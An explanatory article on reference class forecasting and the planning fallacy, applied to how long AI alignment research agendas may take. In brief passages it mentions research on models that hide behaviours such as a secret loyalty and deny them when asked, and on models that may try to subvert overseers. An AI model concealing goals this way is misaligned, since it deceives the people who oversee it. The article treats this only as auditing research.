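# Reference class forecasting for how long AI safety research agendas will take

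## What does it mean to forecast a research agenda from the outside?

Reference class forecasting predicts how long a project will take, or what it will cost, from the results of similar projects that have already ended. The forecaster sets aside the project's own schedule and bases the prediction on the distribution of those results. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the idea in the 1970s, and Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of planning, later developed it into a practical method for large construction projects. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) recounts the UK Department for Transport's decision in 2004 to use it for major transport schemes.

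Forecasting from past cases seems natural for a railway, because the next one closely resembles earlier ones. It is less clear how to do this for a research agenda, meaning a stated line of research with a goal, a method and sometimes a date, because it may aim at something nobody has ever done. AI alignment has many such agendas, and their dates matter a good deal.

### What alignment researchers are trying to finish

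AI alignment is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, which Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* describes as technical work to keep future systems from having large unintended bad effects on the world. The review covers dozens of agendas. Interpretability researchers reverse-engineer the computations inside a model. Others assume that a model may be trying to subvert its overseers and design ways to get useful work from it anyway.

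To forecast a research agenda, an outsider needs a milestone, meaning a result whose achievement they could check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works mostly on theory, reached one in May 2026. The problem was to estimate the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple kind of neural network, over random inputs. The usual approach, sampling, is to run many inputs through the network and average the outputs. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents an algorithm that estimates the average from the network's weights (the numbers that define it) without running the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. ARC has published the code, so anyone can rerun the comparison.

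ARC cares about this because a method that works from the weights might catch a model that behaves well on every training input and badly elsewhere. But the networks in the result had random weights. ARC expects trained networks, the ones that matter in practice, to be much more difficult and has given no date.

A milestone can also be a score on a test. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, that the model does not disclose when asked. A milestone could be for an automated auditor to identify the hidden behaviour in 50 of the 56. It would be clear when this had been reached, although a flaw planted by researchers may be easier or harder to find than one that a model picked up in ordinary training.

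Many goals in the field are not defined precisely enough to tell when they have been met. In June 2026, a researcher at ARC, writing on his own behalf, divided ARC's agenda into five ingredients. The most precise is estimating network outputs. Another is mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag cases where a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons. He says nobody has turned that goal into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Until somebody does, a forecast of when researchers will achieve it can't be clearly judged right or wrong.

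Duration matters because alignment work is meant for particular systems and has to be ready before they arrive. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described a race between interpretability and model intelligence and argued for more investment in interpretability. Estimates of how long the race will last vary widely. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026), until recently chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks that human actions over the next two to ten years will decide whether smarter-than-human AI kills everyone, and doubts that researchers will settle the main disagreements in time. Paul Christiano, the head of ARC, gave a shorter estimate in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), putting the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers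 do not slow down. He also thinks that no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of letting humans control such a system.

These are personal judgements, but the worry behind them is common. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), written with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, warns that capabilities are rising faster than the ability to measure and manage the risks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company cannot assume alignment will keep pace. A method that its inventors expected in two years and delivered in four would come too late if Irving's window turns out to be three years, but the delay would hardly matter if the window is ten.

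### The curriculum project

The standard illustration of forecasting from the outside is an episode from Kahneman's career. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a high-school curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making. The team included experienced teachers, some of his psychology students, and Seymour Fox, a dean at the Hebrew University and an expert in curriculum development. After about a year of Friday meetings, they had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. Kahneman then asked everyone to write down, privately, how long the team would need to hand a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. He writes in *Beware the 'inside view'* that the answers clustered around two years and ranged from one and a half to two and a half.

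Next he asked Fox how much longer other teams developing a curriculum from scratch had needed from the same stage. Fox, visibly embarrassed, said that about 40 percent of them had never finished. Among those that did, he could think of none that took less than seven years or more than ten. Kahneman asked how his own team compared with these others in skills and resources, and Fox said it was slightly below average.

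Fox had known all of this a few minutes earlier, but he had not connected it to his own estimate, which fell well within the group's optimistic range. After a short discussion, the team carried on as before. It finished the book eight years later. By then Kahneman had left the country and the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and Kahneman says that nobody ever used the textbook.

The tellings differ in small ways that don't affect the point. Flyvbjerg says the curriculum was "rarely used". The earlier version in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993), which the forum post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* quotes at length, places the project in 1976 and rounds the 40 percent up to "an even chance of failure". More seriously, Fox was working from memory on a modest number of teams, and Kahneman calls the forecast's accuracy "surely a fluke", so the argument for the method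 has to rest on larger collections of projects.

The team's own estimate was an **inside view**, an estimate based on the details of the project itself. The members knew how many chapters they planned and how long the first two had taken, and they assumed the rest would go at the same pace. According to Kahneman, they overlooked that the early chapters were easier than the later ones and that commitment was probably at its peak, and nobody could have foreseen the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic crises that later stopped work for long periods. Fox's recollection provided an **outside view**, an estimate based on the results of similar past projects. It requires no list of possible troubles, because the durations of past projects already include any delays those projects had. The past projects used for comparison are the **reference class**, which for Fox was the teams he remembered.

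Kahneman and Tversky had drawn this distinction years before in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), calling the two an internal and an external approach. In the same paper, they named the **planning fallacy**, which is expecting one's own project to go to plan while knowing that similar projects did not. Their first example of people prone to it was scientists and writers, and psychologists have since studied the tendency in experiments.

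An outside view is meant as a starting point. Kahneman describes a baseline prediction as the one to make about a case when we know only its category. If we know only that a woman lives in New York City, our best guess at her height is the average for women there. If we then learn that her son is the starting center of his school's basketball team, we revise the guess upward. Fox's remark that the team was slightly below average was likewise a reason to revise the baseline, in this case toward a more pessimistic forecast.

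Choosing the reference class is the harder part of the method, which Flyvbjerg reduces to three steps: find a class, establish its distribution, and place the project in it. Alignment research faces two limitations that he acknowledges. The choice of class becomes more difficult for ventures with few precedents, such as new and unfamiliar technologies, and an outside view may miss outcomes more extreme than any in the record.

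### Lateness, time to solution and the chance of success

Fox's answer contained several pieces of information, and discussions of research timelines often run them together.

One thing to forecast is how late a project will be relative to its plan. The usual measure is the **overrun ratio**, the actual duration (or cost) divided by the first estimate. The curriculum team expected to need two more years and took eight, a ratio of 4. Including the year it had already worked, the project took nine years against an expected three, a ratio of 3. Ratios from different projects are therefore comparable only if they are measured from the same stage.

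Kahneman and Tversky noted that development projects in different technologies may be easier to compare by percentage overrun than by absolute cost, because forecasting cost draws attention to what is unique about a project, while forecasting overrun draws attention to how realistic planners tend to be. If they are right, records from railways or software could help forecast how long an alignment project will take, even though the work has nothing in common. That is a big assumption, and the method helps only where somebody made a plan with a date.

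Another quantity to forecast is how long an open problem will stay open. ARC has set no date for handling trained networks, so a forecaster has no estimate on which to base an overrun ratio. Kahneman and Tversky were pessimistic about such cases. They gave the date of an effective cure for leukemia as an example of an essentially unique problem, for which the expert has little or no record of similar outcomes and must rely on the particulars. A forecaster can still look at how long other problems stayed open, but their starting points are often arguable. ARC introduced the general algorithm behind its 2026 result in 2022, but took up the principle of matching random sampling only about a year before that result, so the problem took about four years or about one, depending on which event counts as the start.

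A forecast for a research milestone needs both a chance of ever reaching it and a distribution of dates if it is reached. Fox's range of seven to ten years described only the teams that finished, and leaving out the other 40 percent makes the forecast much too optimistic. Suppose the finishing times were spread evenly between seven and ten years. The typical finisher then took eight and a half years, but a team at the starting point had only a 20 percent chance of finishing within eight years (a third of the 60 percent that ever finished). It took nine and a half years before half of all the teams had a textbook, and if more than half had given up, that point would never have been reached.

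A finished project may also go unused. The curriculum team completed its book, but by then the ministry no longer wanted it. An alignment method that works on last year's models could likewise meet its milestone and never be used.

### Targets and forecasts

A **target** is a date someone tries to meet, while a **forecast** is the date they expect, with a probability attached. People use the same words for both ("we will have this by 2027"), but a team may reasonably set a target to concentrate effort even if it expects to miss it.

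In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company aimed to build an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. He attached no probability to either date. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern goal on time. This is weak evidence of how well the company forecasts, because nobody outside knows how likely it had thought success was.

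Amodei's April 2025 essay on interpretability contains both a target and a forecast. The target was Anthropic's goal that interpretability could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the forecast, he said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or by 2030 to 2035. The two descriptions differ, and neither specifies what "reliable" or "most" would mean in a test, but they are similar enough to show how the choice of date affects an overrun ratio. If researchers reached both in April 2032, seven years after the essay, the work would have taken about 2.6 times as long as the target allowed, counting "by 2027" as the end of that year, but it would have finished within the forecast range.

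## How is a reference class forecast made, and how accurate has it been?

Kahneman and Tversky's *Intuitive Prediction*, published in a 1979 volume on forecasting, describes how to correct a best guess for a project by moving it toward the average of the reference class and widening the range around it toward the spread of outcomes in that class. In 2003 Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo brought the idea to business readers in a *Harvard Business Review* article, "Delusions of Success". Applying it to a real project required records of both the expected and actual cost of each earlier project, and the existing collections were small.

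Flyvbjerg and two colleagues assembled a larger dataset of 258 transport projects in 20 countries (Flyvbjerg 2013, *Survival of the Un-fittest*). Measured in constant prices from the decision to build, the average cost overrun was 44.7 percent for rail, 33.8 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4 percent for roads. Estimates had not become more accurate over 70 years. None of the several hundred forecasts the team reviewed was a reference class forecast.

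In 2003 the UK Treasury warned in its *Green Book*, the manual for appraising public spending, that appraisers tend to be too optimistic, and told departments to correct for this with data from past projects. The Department for Transport hired Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi to work out the corrections. From August 2004, local authorities that wanted government money for transport schemes had to use them.

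### From past overruns to an uplift

The forecaster first chooses a class of past projects. Flyvbjerg says it must be broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough that its members resemble the new project. He and the consultancy Cowi grouped transport projects into categories with a similar risk of overrun: 172 roads, 46 rail projects, and 34 bridges and tunnels. Only three of the rail projects were British, according to *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), a revision that Oxford Global Projects wrote for the UK Department for Transport. As a rule of thumb, Flyvbjerg and Budzier's *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) recommends using at least 20 to 30 past projects.

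Statistical tests can help decide how narrow the class should be, but they don't settle the matter. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2019) assembled data on 274 dams for their *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project*, which concerned a Canadian hydroelectric scheme. The 19 Canadian dams went over budget by 41 percent on average, and dams elsewhere by 99 percent. Because the difference was not statistically significant, Flyvbjerg and Budzier kept the foreign dams in the class. But with only 19 Canadian dams, a test could easily miss a real difference, so a Canadian planner could reasonably have wondered whether the larger class was too pessimistic.

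The forecaster then builds a distribution of cost overruns. For each past project, the forecaster divides actual cost by estimated cost and subtracts one, removing inflation and always using the estimate from the same stage of planning. Sorting the results shows what share of projects stayed at or below any given overrun. Among the 172 roads, 40 percent had overruns of 10 percent or less, and 80 percent had overruns of 32 percent or less.

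The last step is to place the new project in this distribution by choosing an acceptable risk of overrun and reading off the matching **uplift**, the percentage to add to the estimate. In the notation of Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016), in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects*, the uplift for a chance *p* of staying within budget is

Q(p) = inf{x : p ≤ P(X ≤ x)}

where *X* is the overrun of a past project. In words, it is the smallest overrun that at least a share *p* of past projects did not exceed.

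For rail, planners who accept a 50 percent risk of overrun add 40 percent to the estimate. Those who accept a 20 percent risk add 57 percent, and those who accept a 10 percent risk add 68 percent. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) applies this to a railway with an initial estimate of £4 billion. At a 50 percent risk, the planners add £1.6 billion, for a total of £5.6 billion. At a 10 percent risk, they add £2.7 billion, for a total of £6.7 billion. An investor with many projects can accept the 50 percent risk because savings on some projects offset overruns on others, but the sponsor of a single project usually wants more certainty.

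The forecaster may then adjust the uplift if the new project differs from those in the class. Flyvbjerg permits a lower uplift only with evidence that the team estimates better than its predecessors did, because otherwise the adjustment would reintroduce the optimism.

The first practical use came in October 2004, when the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed plans for Line 2 of the Edinburgh tram for the Scottish Parliament. The promoters had added 25 percent to a base cost of £255 million for contingency and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Using the rail uplifts, Arup calculated that the budget would need to be £357 million for a 50 percent chance of staying within it and £400 million for an 80 percent chance. Arup thought even these figures might be too low, because the uplifts were designed for plans at a later stage.

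Flyvbjerg and Budzier report that the tram ended up 52 percent over cost in real terms, between the 40 and 57 percent uplifts. The comparison is loose because the project went through two more business cases after Arup's review. In the project's own risk analysis, built from a list of possible problems, the uplift needed for a 90 percent chance of staying within budget was only 15 percent.

Uplifts also change as records accumulate, and an official figure based on a few dozen projects can change a lot. For the 2020 update, Oxford Global Projects had 355 rail projects instead of 46. The uplift for a 50 percent risk of overrun fell from 40 to 19 percent, while the uplift for a 20 percent risk barely moved, from 57 to 60 percent. The reserve for a 50 percent risk on the £4 billion railway would therefore shrink from £1.6 billion to about £760 million.

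The uplift also depends on the stage of planning. A rail estimate made at the earliest formal stage needs an uplift of 121 percent to reduce the risk of overrun to 20 percent, about twice the uplift needed at the decision to build. The median stays at 19 percent. If research resembles rail in this respect, a new agenda should have a much wider forecast range than one well under way, even if the central forecasts are similar.

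### Tests of accuracy

In one of the best-known checks of reference class forecasting, Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok collected records of 25 major road projects built in Hong Kong between 1993 and 2011. For 18 of them, they had usable cost estimates from the earliest planning stage. They left out one project at a time, calculated uplifts from the other 17, and checked whether these would have covered the omitted project's actual cost. The uplift meant to be enough half the time was enough in 9 of the 18 cases, and the uplift meant to be enough 80 percent of the time was enough in 14. They conclude that the reference class is robust.

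The check is much weaker than it looks, because the count would have been nine of 18 whatever the overruns had been. When a project is removed, the median of the rest is below its overrun if that overrun was among the nine largest, and above it otherwise. The result at the 80 percent level is nearly as predetermined. A real test needs projects that finished after the forecasters compiled the class, or at least a comparison with another method.

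*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared reference class forecasting with two other methods, using data from 56 construction projects. One was Monte Carlo simulation, in which planners give each task a range of possible costs or durations and a computer draws thousands of combinations. The other was earned value management, which projects the final cost and finishing date from progress so far. Reference class forecasting performed best for both cost and time. The paper also tested four reference classes, ranging from a whole sector to a single company's projects, and the narrowest gave the most accurate cost forecasts. Reference class forecasts were also the most stable, but any forecast that is made once and never revised will be stable.

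The gains in a follow-up study were modest. For *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam asked 76 project managers which properties make projects similar, then built classes from 52 real projects. In their preliminary results, the method improved accuracy by an average of 4.3 percentage points for time and 2.6 for cost. Matching projects on one property improved time forecasts by 2.2 points, and matching on five improved them by 6.9. When the researchers also allowed for the variance of past errors, the forecasts became less accurate than the original ones, probably because they were too pessimistic.

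The 2020 update reviews several other tests. It comes from a consultancy whose database grew out of Flyvbjerg's, so its source has an interest in the method, but it includes unfavorable results. In a study of 420 building projects in Turkey, Bayram and Al-Jibouri used three quarters of the projects to set up each technique and the rest to test it. Reference class forecasting was the most accurate in the early stages, but other statistical techniques did better once the design was complete. A model that predicted overruns from their causes was more accurate than reference class forecasting for infrastructure in Saudi Arabia. A study of 65 chemical projects at one company concluded that the method suits only large projects that fall into uniform groups.

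The update recommends combining the outside view with a detailed estimate of the project itself. In a study of eight car-manufacturing plans, a combined forecast had a lower error than either method alone. All of these tests predate 2022, and none involves research.

The sharpest criticism of the method comes from *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* (Themsen, 2019), which followed a Danish programme to replace all the country's railway signals. In January 2009, parliament approved 23.6 billion kroner for the programme, based on a reference class forecast. After nearly seven years, Rail Net Denmark, which ran the programme, admitted to difficulties, and its chief executive, finance chief and programme director soon resigned. Over the next two years, the new managers announced that they would spend the entire 4.3 billion kroner reserve, finish at least nine years late and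 scale back the programme's ambitions.

Themsen argues that the method can't remove bias, because every estimate comes from people, documents and techniques that each have their own slant. One failure doesn't refute the method, since a budget with an 80 percent chance of being enough should fall short one time in five. But Themsen has a point that the method still relies on judgement, because someone has to choose the class, produce the base estimate and decide how much risk to accept. A cost uplift also does nothing to protect the schedule.

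There is also weak evidence that reference class forecasts can be too high. In 2012 an official at the UK transport department told Flyvbjerg's team that project costs were well under control and that the uplifts were too high compared with actual results. Flyvbjerg also acknowledges that large reserves can lead to more spending. In Hong Kong, however, half the projects cost less than their early estimates.

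### Fat tails

In some fields, a few projects overrun by far more than the rest. The distribution of overruns then has a **fat tail**, meaning that extreme overruns are far more common than a bell curve would predict. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects from companies and US government agencies, with estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them. The median project came in on budget, but the mean ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.8. The worst overrun was on a small software customisation job, which was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000, about 280 times as much.

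The researchers found that above a ratio of 2 the data fit a power law, in which the density of projects at ratio *x* is proportional to x^−α, with α about 2.3, so the share of projects above ratio *x* is proportional to x^−1.3. Of the projects that at least double their budgets, about 41 percent reach four times the budget and about 5 percent reach 20 times. If the ratios followed a bell curve, a project would almost never reach 20 times its budget.

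This changes which statistics a forecaster can trust. When α is below 3, the variance is infinite, so a standard deviation calculated from past projects does not converge as more data come in. In part of the upper tail of the IT data, α is below 2, which makes the mean infinite too. The average therefore depends heavily on how the analyst treats a few extreme overruns. Oxford Global Projects calculated an average overrun of 42 percent from 5,303 IT projects after dropping the top and bottom 5 percent. The raw mean ratio of 1.8 corresponds to an average overrun of 80 percent.

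Small classes are also misleading because they often contain no rare disasters. If one project in 50 ends in disaster, a class of 20 has about a two in three chance of containing none, and the forecaster would then think the field's risk is moderate. The largest overrun in a sample also keeps growing as the sample gets larger. At the rate the researchers calculate for IT, a sample with ten times as many projects would be expected to have a largest overrun about six times as large.

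The median and the 80 percent uplift are more reliable because they depend on how projects rank, not on how large the worst overruns are. But neither measures how far the projects beyond it overrun. In the 2020 update, a 50 percent uplift covers four out of five IT projects, while the fifth might cost ten times its budget.

The researchers suggest that IT behaves this way because the components of an IT system depend on each other, so a fault in one spreads to others. To test the idea, they simulated projects with 300 components, a few of which had links to many others, and again got a power law. The simulation shows that this mechanism could produce such a tail, but the researchers did not test it on real projects.

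### What counts as an overrun, and what causes it

Much of the argument over Flyvbjerg's figures is about which estimate to measure overruns from. Suppose a parliament approves a bridge at £1 billion, later adds environmental protections costing £200 million, and ends up paying £1.25 billion. The overrun is 25 percent measured from the approved estimate, but about 4 percent measured from the revised estimate of £1.2 billion.

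In 1999, the managers of Denmark's Great Belt and Øresund links argued that their cost overruns should be measured from a later budget and should exclude increases from politically approved design changes. Flyvbjerg, Bruzelius and Rothengatter replied in *Megaprojects and Risk* (2003) that the internationally accepted baseline is the estimate at the time of the decision to build. That baseline is right for judging whether decision makers had good information, since they relied on that estimate. It is less fair for judging the managers' performance.

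Other researchers have reported much smaller overruns. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013) cites an average overrun of 7.9 percent in a 2004 study by Odeck, and overruns of 0 to 20 percent for most of the Dutch projects that Nijkamp and Ubbels examined. An overrun figure means little unless readers know which projects it covers and at what stage the costs were estimated.

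Researchers also disagree about what causes overruns. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late* (2018) summarises the position of Peter Love, a professor at Curtin University in Australia. He and Ahiaga-Dagbui divide the field into "evolution theorists", who attribute overruns to changes in a project's scope as it develops, and "psycho strategists", led by Flyvbjerg, who attribute them to optimism and deception. Love is wary of blaming people's behaviour and puts more weight on scope. He also criticises researchers for studying causes one at a time, because causes interact, and a pattern in the combined data can disappear or reverse once another factor is taken into account.

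Flyvbjerg and Budzier accept that scope changes, difficult ground and bad weather all raise costs, but argue that planners know such things happen and still allow too little for them, so underestimation is the root cause of overruns. If honest error were to blame, they say, overruns and underruns should be about equally common, but 77 percent of the dams cost more than estimated. Honest errors should also shrink with experience, but dam estimates haven't improved in 60 years.

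This evidence shows that estimates are too low, but it doesn't show why. If designs usually grow after approval, scope changes alone would produce the same pattern. Oxford Global Projects calls scope change a key explanation for cost overruns, mainly in the tail of the distribution. Flyvbjerg's own team also found an exception to the lack of improvement in Hong Kong, where cost estimates became more accurate over time, with a shift around 1993, when the government introduced a formal risk procedure. Flyvbjerg acknowledges that most experiments on optimism come from simple, non-professional settings. He doubts that trained forecasters would repeat an innocent mistake for decades, which is partly why he suspects **strategic misrepresentation**, meaning deliberately low estimates made to win approval or funding.

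A forecaster often doesn't need to know why past estimates fell short, because the uplift corrects for the typical shortfall whatever its cause. The cause matters when people can respond to the correction. For example, a city competing for a grant could submit a lower base estimate once it knows that officials will add 40 percent. Flyvbjerg expects little from the method in such situations unless someone holds forecasters accountable, for instance by requiring independent reviews and making promoters bear the cost of their own errors.

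Before calling a research agenda late, an outsider has to decide which version of its plan to use as the baseline. Agendas seldom have a moment that corresponds to the decision to build in a construction project, and their goals often shift along the way.

### The record for time

Researchers have studied delays less than costs. The 2020 update has fewer schedule records than cost records for every major type of project. Each percentage in the table is the uplift a planner would add to the estimate made at the decision to build, for the stated chance of staying within the increased estimate.

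| Project type | Cost: projects | Cost: 50% chance | Cost: 80% chance | Time: projects | Time: 50% chance | Time: 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 355 | 19% | 60% | 133 | 20% | 61% |
| Roads | 977 | 16% | 47% | 340 | 11% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 117 | 20% | 62% | 54 | 4% | 40% |
| Buildings | 149 | 13% | 84% | 112 | 5% | 68% |
| IT | 5,303 | 0% | 50% | 1,318 | 0% | 58% |

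The typical delay is small, and for IT projects it is zero, but one project in five takes at least 40 to 68 percent longer than planned. The curriculum team's delay was much longer.

Narrowing the class can change the forecast substantially. Of the 36 British IT projects with schedule data, half ran at least 51 percent late, and the uplift for an 80 percent chance of finishing on time is 140 percent. For a project planned to take two years, the international IT figures give even odds of finishing on time and an 80 percent chance of finishing within about three years and two months. The British figures give even odds of finishing within about three years and an 80 percent chance of finishing within about four years and ten months. The consultancy's rules would allow either forecast, since the British class is larger than its minimum of 20 projects.

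A single company's projects can also be very different from the pooled data. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues cite a study by Little of 106 software projects at one company. On average, the projects took twice as long as estimated, and the worst overran by close to 700 percent.

Better planning may also reduce delays less than it reduces cost overruns. In Hong Kong, the average cost overrun was close to zero when measured against the last estimate before construction, but nine out of ten projects still finished later than estimated at that point, by an average of 18 percent. Measured from the earliest stage, the average delay was 58 percent, and more than half of a typical project's duration came before construction began.

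Extreme overruns are less severe for time than for cost. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues fitted a power law with α of 3.3 to schedule data from 962 IT projects, which gives a tail thinner than the one for cost and a finite variance. In the tail, about one in 20 cost overruns above a given size is more than ten times that size, compared with about one in 200 delays.

Part of that difference may come from which projects are in the records. The IT collection leaves out cancelled projects, and a project running many years late is a likely candidate for cancellation. This is a form of **survivorship bias**, the distortion that comes from counting only finished or remembered projects. Road and rail planners can often tolerate it because, in Hong Kong for example, the government rarely abandons a road project once it has broadly accepted it. The abandoned curriculum projects show that the bias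 is too large to ignore when planning research.

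## Why do researchers underestimate how long their work will take?

To find out why people underestimate how long tasks take, psychologists have asked them to predict when they will finish one and then checked when they did. Most participants were students and most tasks were small, but one of the earliest experiments used something close to a research project.

### The thesis experiment

For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross phoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were in the last semester of an honours thesis. Each student predicted when they would hand it in, and gave two more dates, one if everything went as well as it possibly could and one if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded the actual dates.

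The students' best guesses averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5, an overrun ratio of about 1.6. Their best-case predictions averaged 27.4 days and their worst-case predictions 48.6. About 30 percent of the students finished by their best guess, and fewer than half finished even by their worst-case date. The averages leave out four students who had still not submitted two semesters later, so the real gap was larger.

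The predictions were still useful, because students who expected to take longer generally did. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77. In a case like this, a forecaster would do better to lengthen everyone's estimate than to ignore the estimates.

In a second study, 104 students each named a piece of academic work and another task, such as fixing a bicycle, that they intended to finish within a week. On average, they predicted that the academic work would take 5.8 days, and it took 10.7. They were 74 percent sure on average that they would meet their prediction, but only 37 percent did. Buehler and his colleagues had told some of the students in advance that they would check the predictions against the results. This made no difference, which suggests that the students weren't just trying to sound diligent.

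### Why people ignore their own past

A third study asked students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school assignment. About 71 percent of their thoughts were plans for doing the work, and only 3 percent were about what might go wrong. Seven percent were about past experience, nearly all of it with projects that had gone well.

Buehler and colleagues suggest that planning directs people's attention to the future, that past projects can seem too different from the current one to be a guide, and that people explain away their past failures. The students described a time they had finished late and a time a friend had. Independent raters judged the causes students gave for their own lateness to be more temporary and more specific to that project than the causes they gave for their friend's. However, the students chose which occasions to describe, and may have picked ones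 that really were unusual.

The fourth study tested whether reminding people of their past makes their predictions more accurate. The 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. One group only predicted when they would finish, and was too optimistic by 1.3 days on average. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such assignments, and was still a day too optimistic. A third group also had to work out when they would finish this assignment if they behaved as usual, and to describe how that could happen. On average, the third group predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, and 60 percent of them finished within the time they had predicted, compared with 29 percent of the first group.

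But their individual predictions were no more accurate. The typical prediction missed by about two days in all three groups, though in the third group predictions were as likely to be too early as too late. An unbiased method like this helps much more when forecasting 50 research projects than when forecasting one.

Forecasts based on past experience can also be too pessimistic. Students said they usually finished about a day before the deadline, but they finished the tutorial much earlier than that. The online essay *Planning Fallacy*, which cites this research, recommends asking how long similar projects took and accepting the answer, ignoring whatever is special about the new one. The essay limits this advice to projects broadly similar to earlier ones. The tutorial seemed to qualify, but following the advice would have predicted too late a finish.

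Outsiders, by contrast, overestimated how long the work would take. In the last study, other students received information about someone in the first group, including that person's own prediction, and estimated when that person would finish. Nearly half of these observers mentioned the person's past record, compared with 2 percent of the people doing the task. The observers predicted 8.5 days on average and the people doing the task had predicted 5.5. The actual average was 6.8 days, close to the 7-day midpoint of the two predictions.

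### Faulty memory, group optimism and deliberate bias

People can underestimate how long their work will take even when they consult past experience. Michael Roy, Nicholas Christenfeld and Craig McKenzie argued in 2005 that memory is part of the problem. People seldom time their work, and they tend to remember tasks as shorter than they were, so predictions based on memory will also be too short.

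Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, studied tasks lasting from one to 15 minutes. People overestimated the length of tasks shorter than two minutes and underestimated longer ones, both when remembering and when predicting. This fits the explanation that people mispredict how long tasks will take because they misremember how long past tasks took, although something else could cause both errors.

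The explanations make more clearly different predictions about unfamiliar tasks. Kahneman and Tversky expected underestimation to be worse when a task seems unique. If faulty memory is to blame, the underestimation should disappear, because people have no shortened memory of the task to rely on. In the laboratory, students folding paper rabbits for the first time overestimated how long it would take, while students who had just finished folding them remembered the job as shorter than it was. By that logic, researchers attempting something entirely new might even overestimate how long it will take. But the result may not apply to research, because folding a paper rabbit takes a few minutes and comes with instructions, unlike solving a new research problem.

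Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie accept that memory bias can coexist with the planning fallacy. The thinking-aloud results suggest that memory bias can't fully explain underestimation, since students hardly mentioned the past, though they may have drawn on it without noticing. If people also remember long projects as shorter than they were, curriculum teams probably took longer than the seven to ten years Seymour Fox recalled.

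Group discussion seems to make time estimates more optimistic, as Buehler, Messervey and Griffin (2005) found, according to a summary by the British Psychological Society. Participants' notes showed that in a group they thought more about their own skill and how able their teammates seemed. The researchers recommend collecting individual forecasts and combining them. This may not be enough for a team that has already planned together, as Kahneman's curriculum team had when its members privately wrote down their estimates.

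Strategic misrepresentation does not explain the student results well, because the students had little to gain from misleading anyone. But estimates change when money depends on them. In *Hidden inefficiency* (2022), Lorko, Servátka and Zhang asked participants to estimate how long they would need to mark every letter S in five tables of S's and 5's, then do it with a timer available. Participants paid only for accurate estimates gave high ones and slowed down to match them. Those paid only for speed worked fastest and underestimated. Those paid for both gave lower estimates than the accuracy-only group and finished sooner, and their estimates were no less accurate.

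A team that always meets its dates may have padded them, and a team under pressure to be quick may promise to finish sooner than it can. The 2020 version of *Hidden inefficiency* cites a review of earlier experiments in which paying people for speed usually lowered their estimates more than it shortened the work.

*An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* proposes that people sincerely believe a task will be easy because they enjoy looking forward to an easy task, and that pleasure outweighs the average harm from planning badly. The model predicts that paying people for accuracy reduces the bias and paying them for speed makes it worse. Since sincere forecasts can also change with pay, experiments on pay can't easily separate deception from wishful thinking.

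Researchers applying for funding have clearer reasons to understate how long their work will take. Lorko and colleagues cite interviews in which software managers raised estimates for fear of overruns and lowered them for fear of cancellation. Applicants competing for a grant are closer to the second case, because a realistic schedule could make them lose it.

### What happens when planners see past durations

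*How to Improve the Accuracy of Project Schedules* (2019), also by Lorko, Servátka and Zhang, reports the most direct experimental test of the outside view. Participants had to find the two numbers that add up to 100 in each of ten grids of 16 numbers. They first estimated how long this would take, and earned money both for accurate estimates and for quick, correct work. The instructions did not mention that the numbers were decimals, so the task looked much easier than it was.

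Some participants also learned that people in an earlier session had taken 18 minutes and 13 seconds on average. They learned this either before estimating or afterwards, with a chance to revise. Another group wasn't told the average but saw a sample grid, which revealed the decimals. The table gives medians in seconds. The error is the absolute difference between estimate and result.

| What participants received | Estimate | Actual time | Error |
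|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 270 | 919 | 682 |
| Past average, before estimating | 900 | 818 | 184 |
| Past average, after a first estimate | 900 | 847 | 412 |
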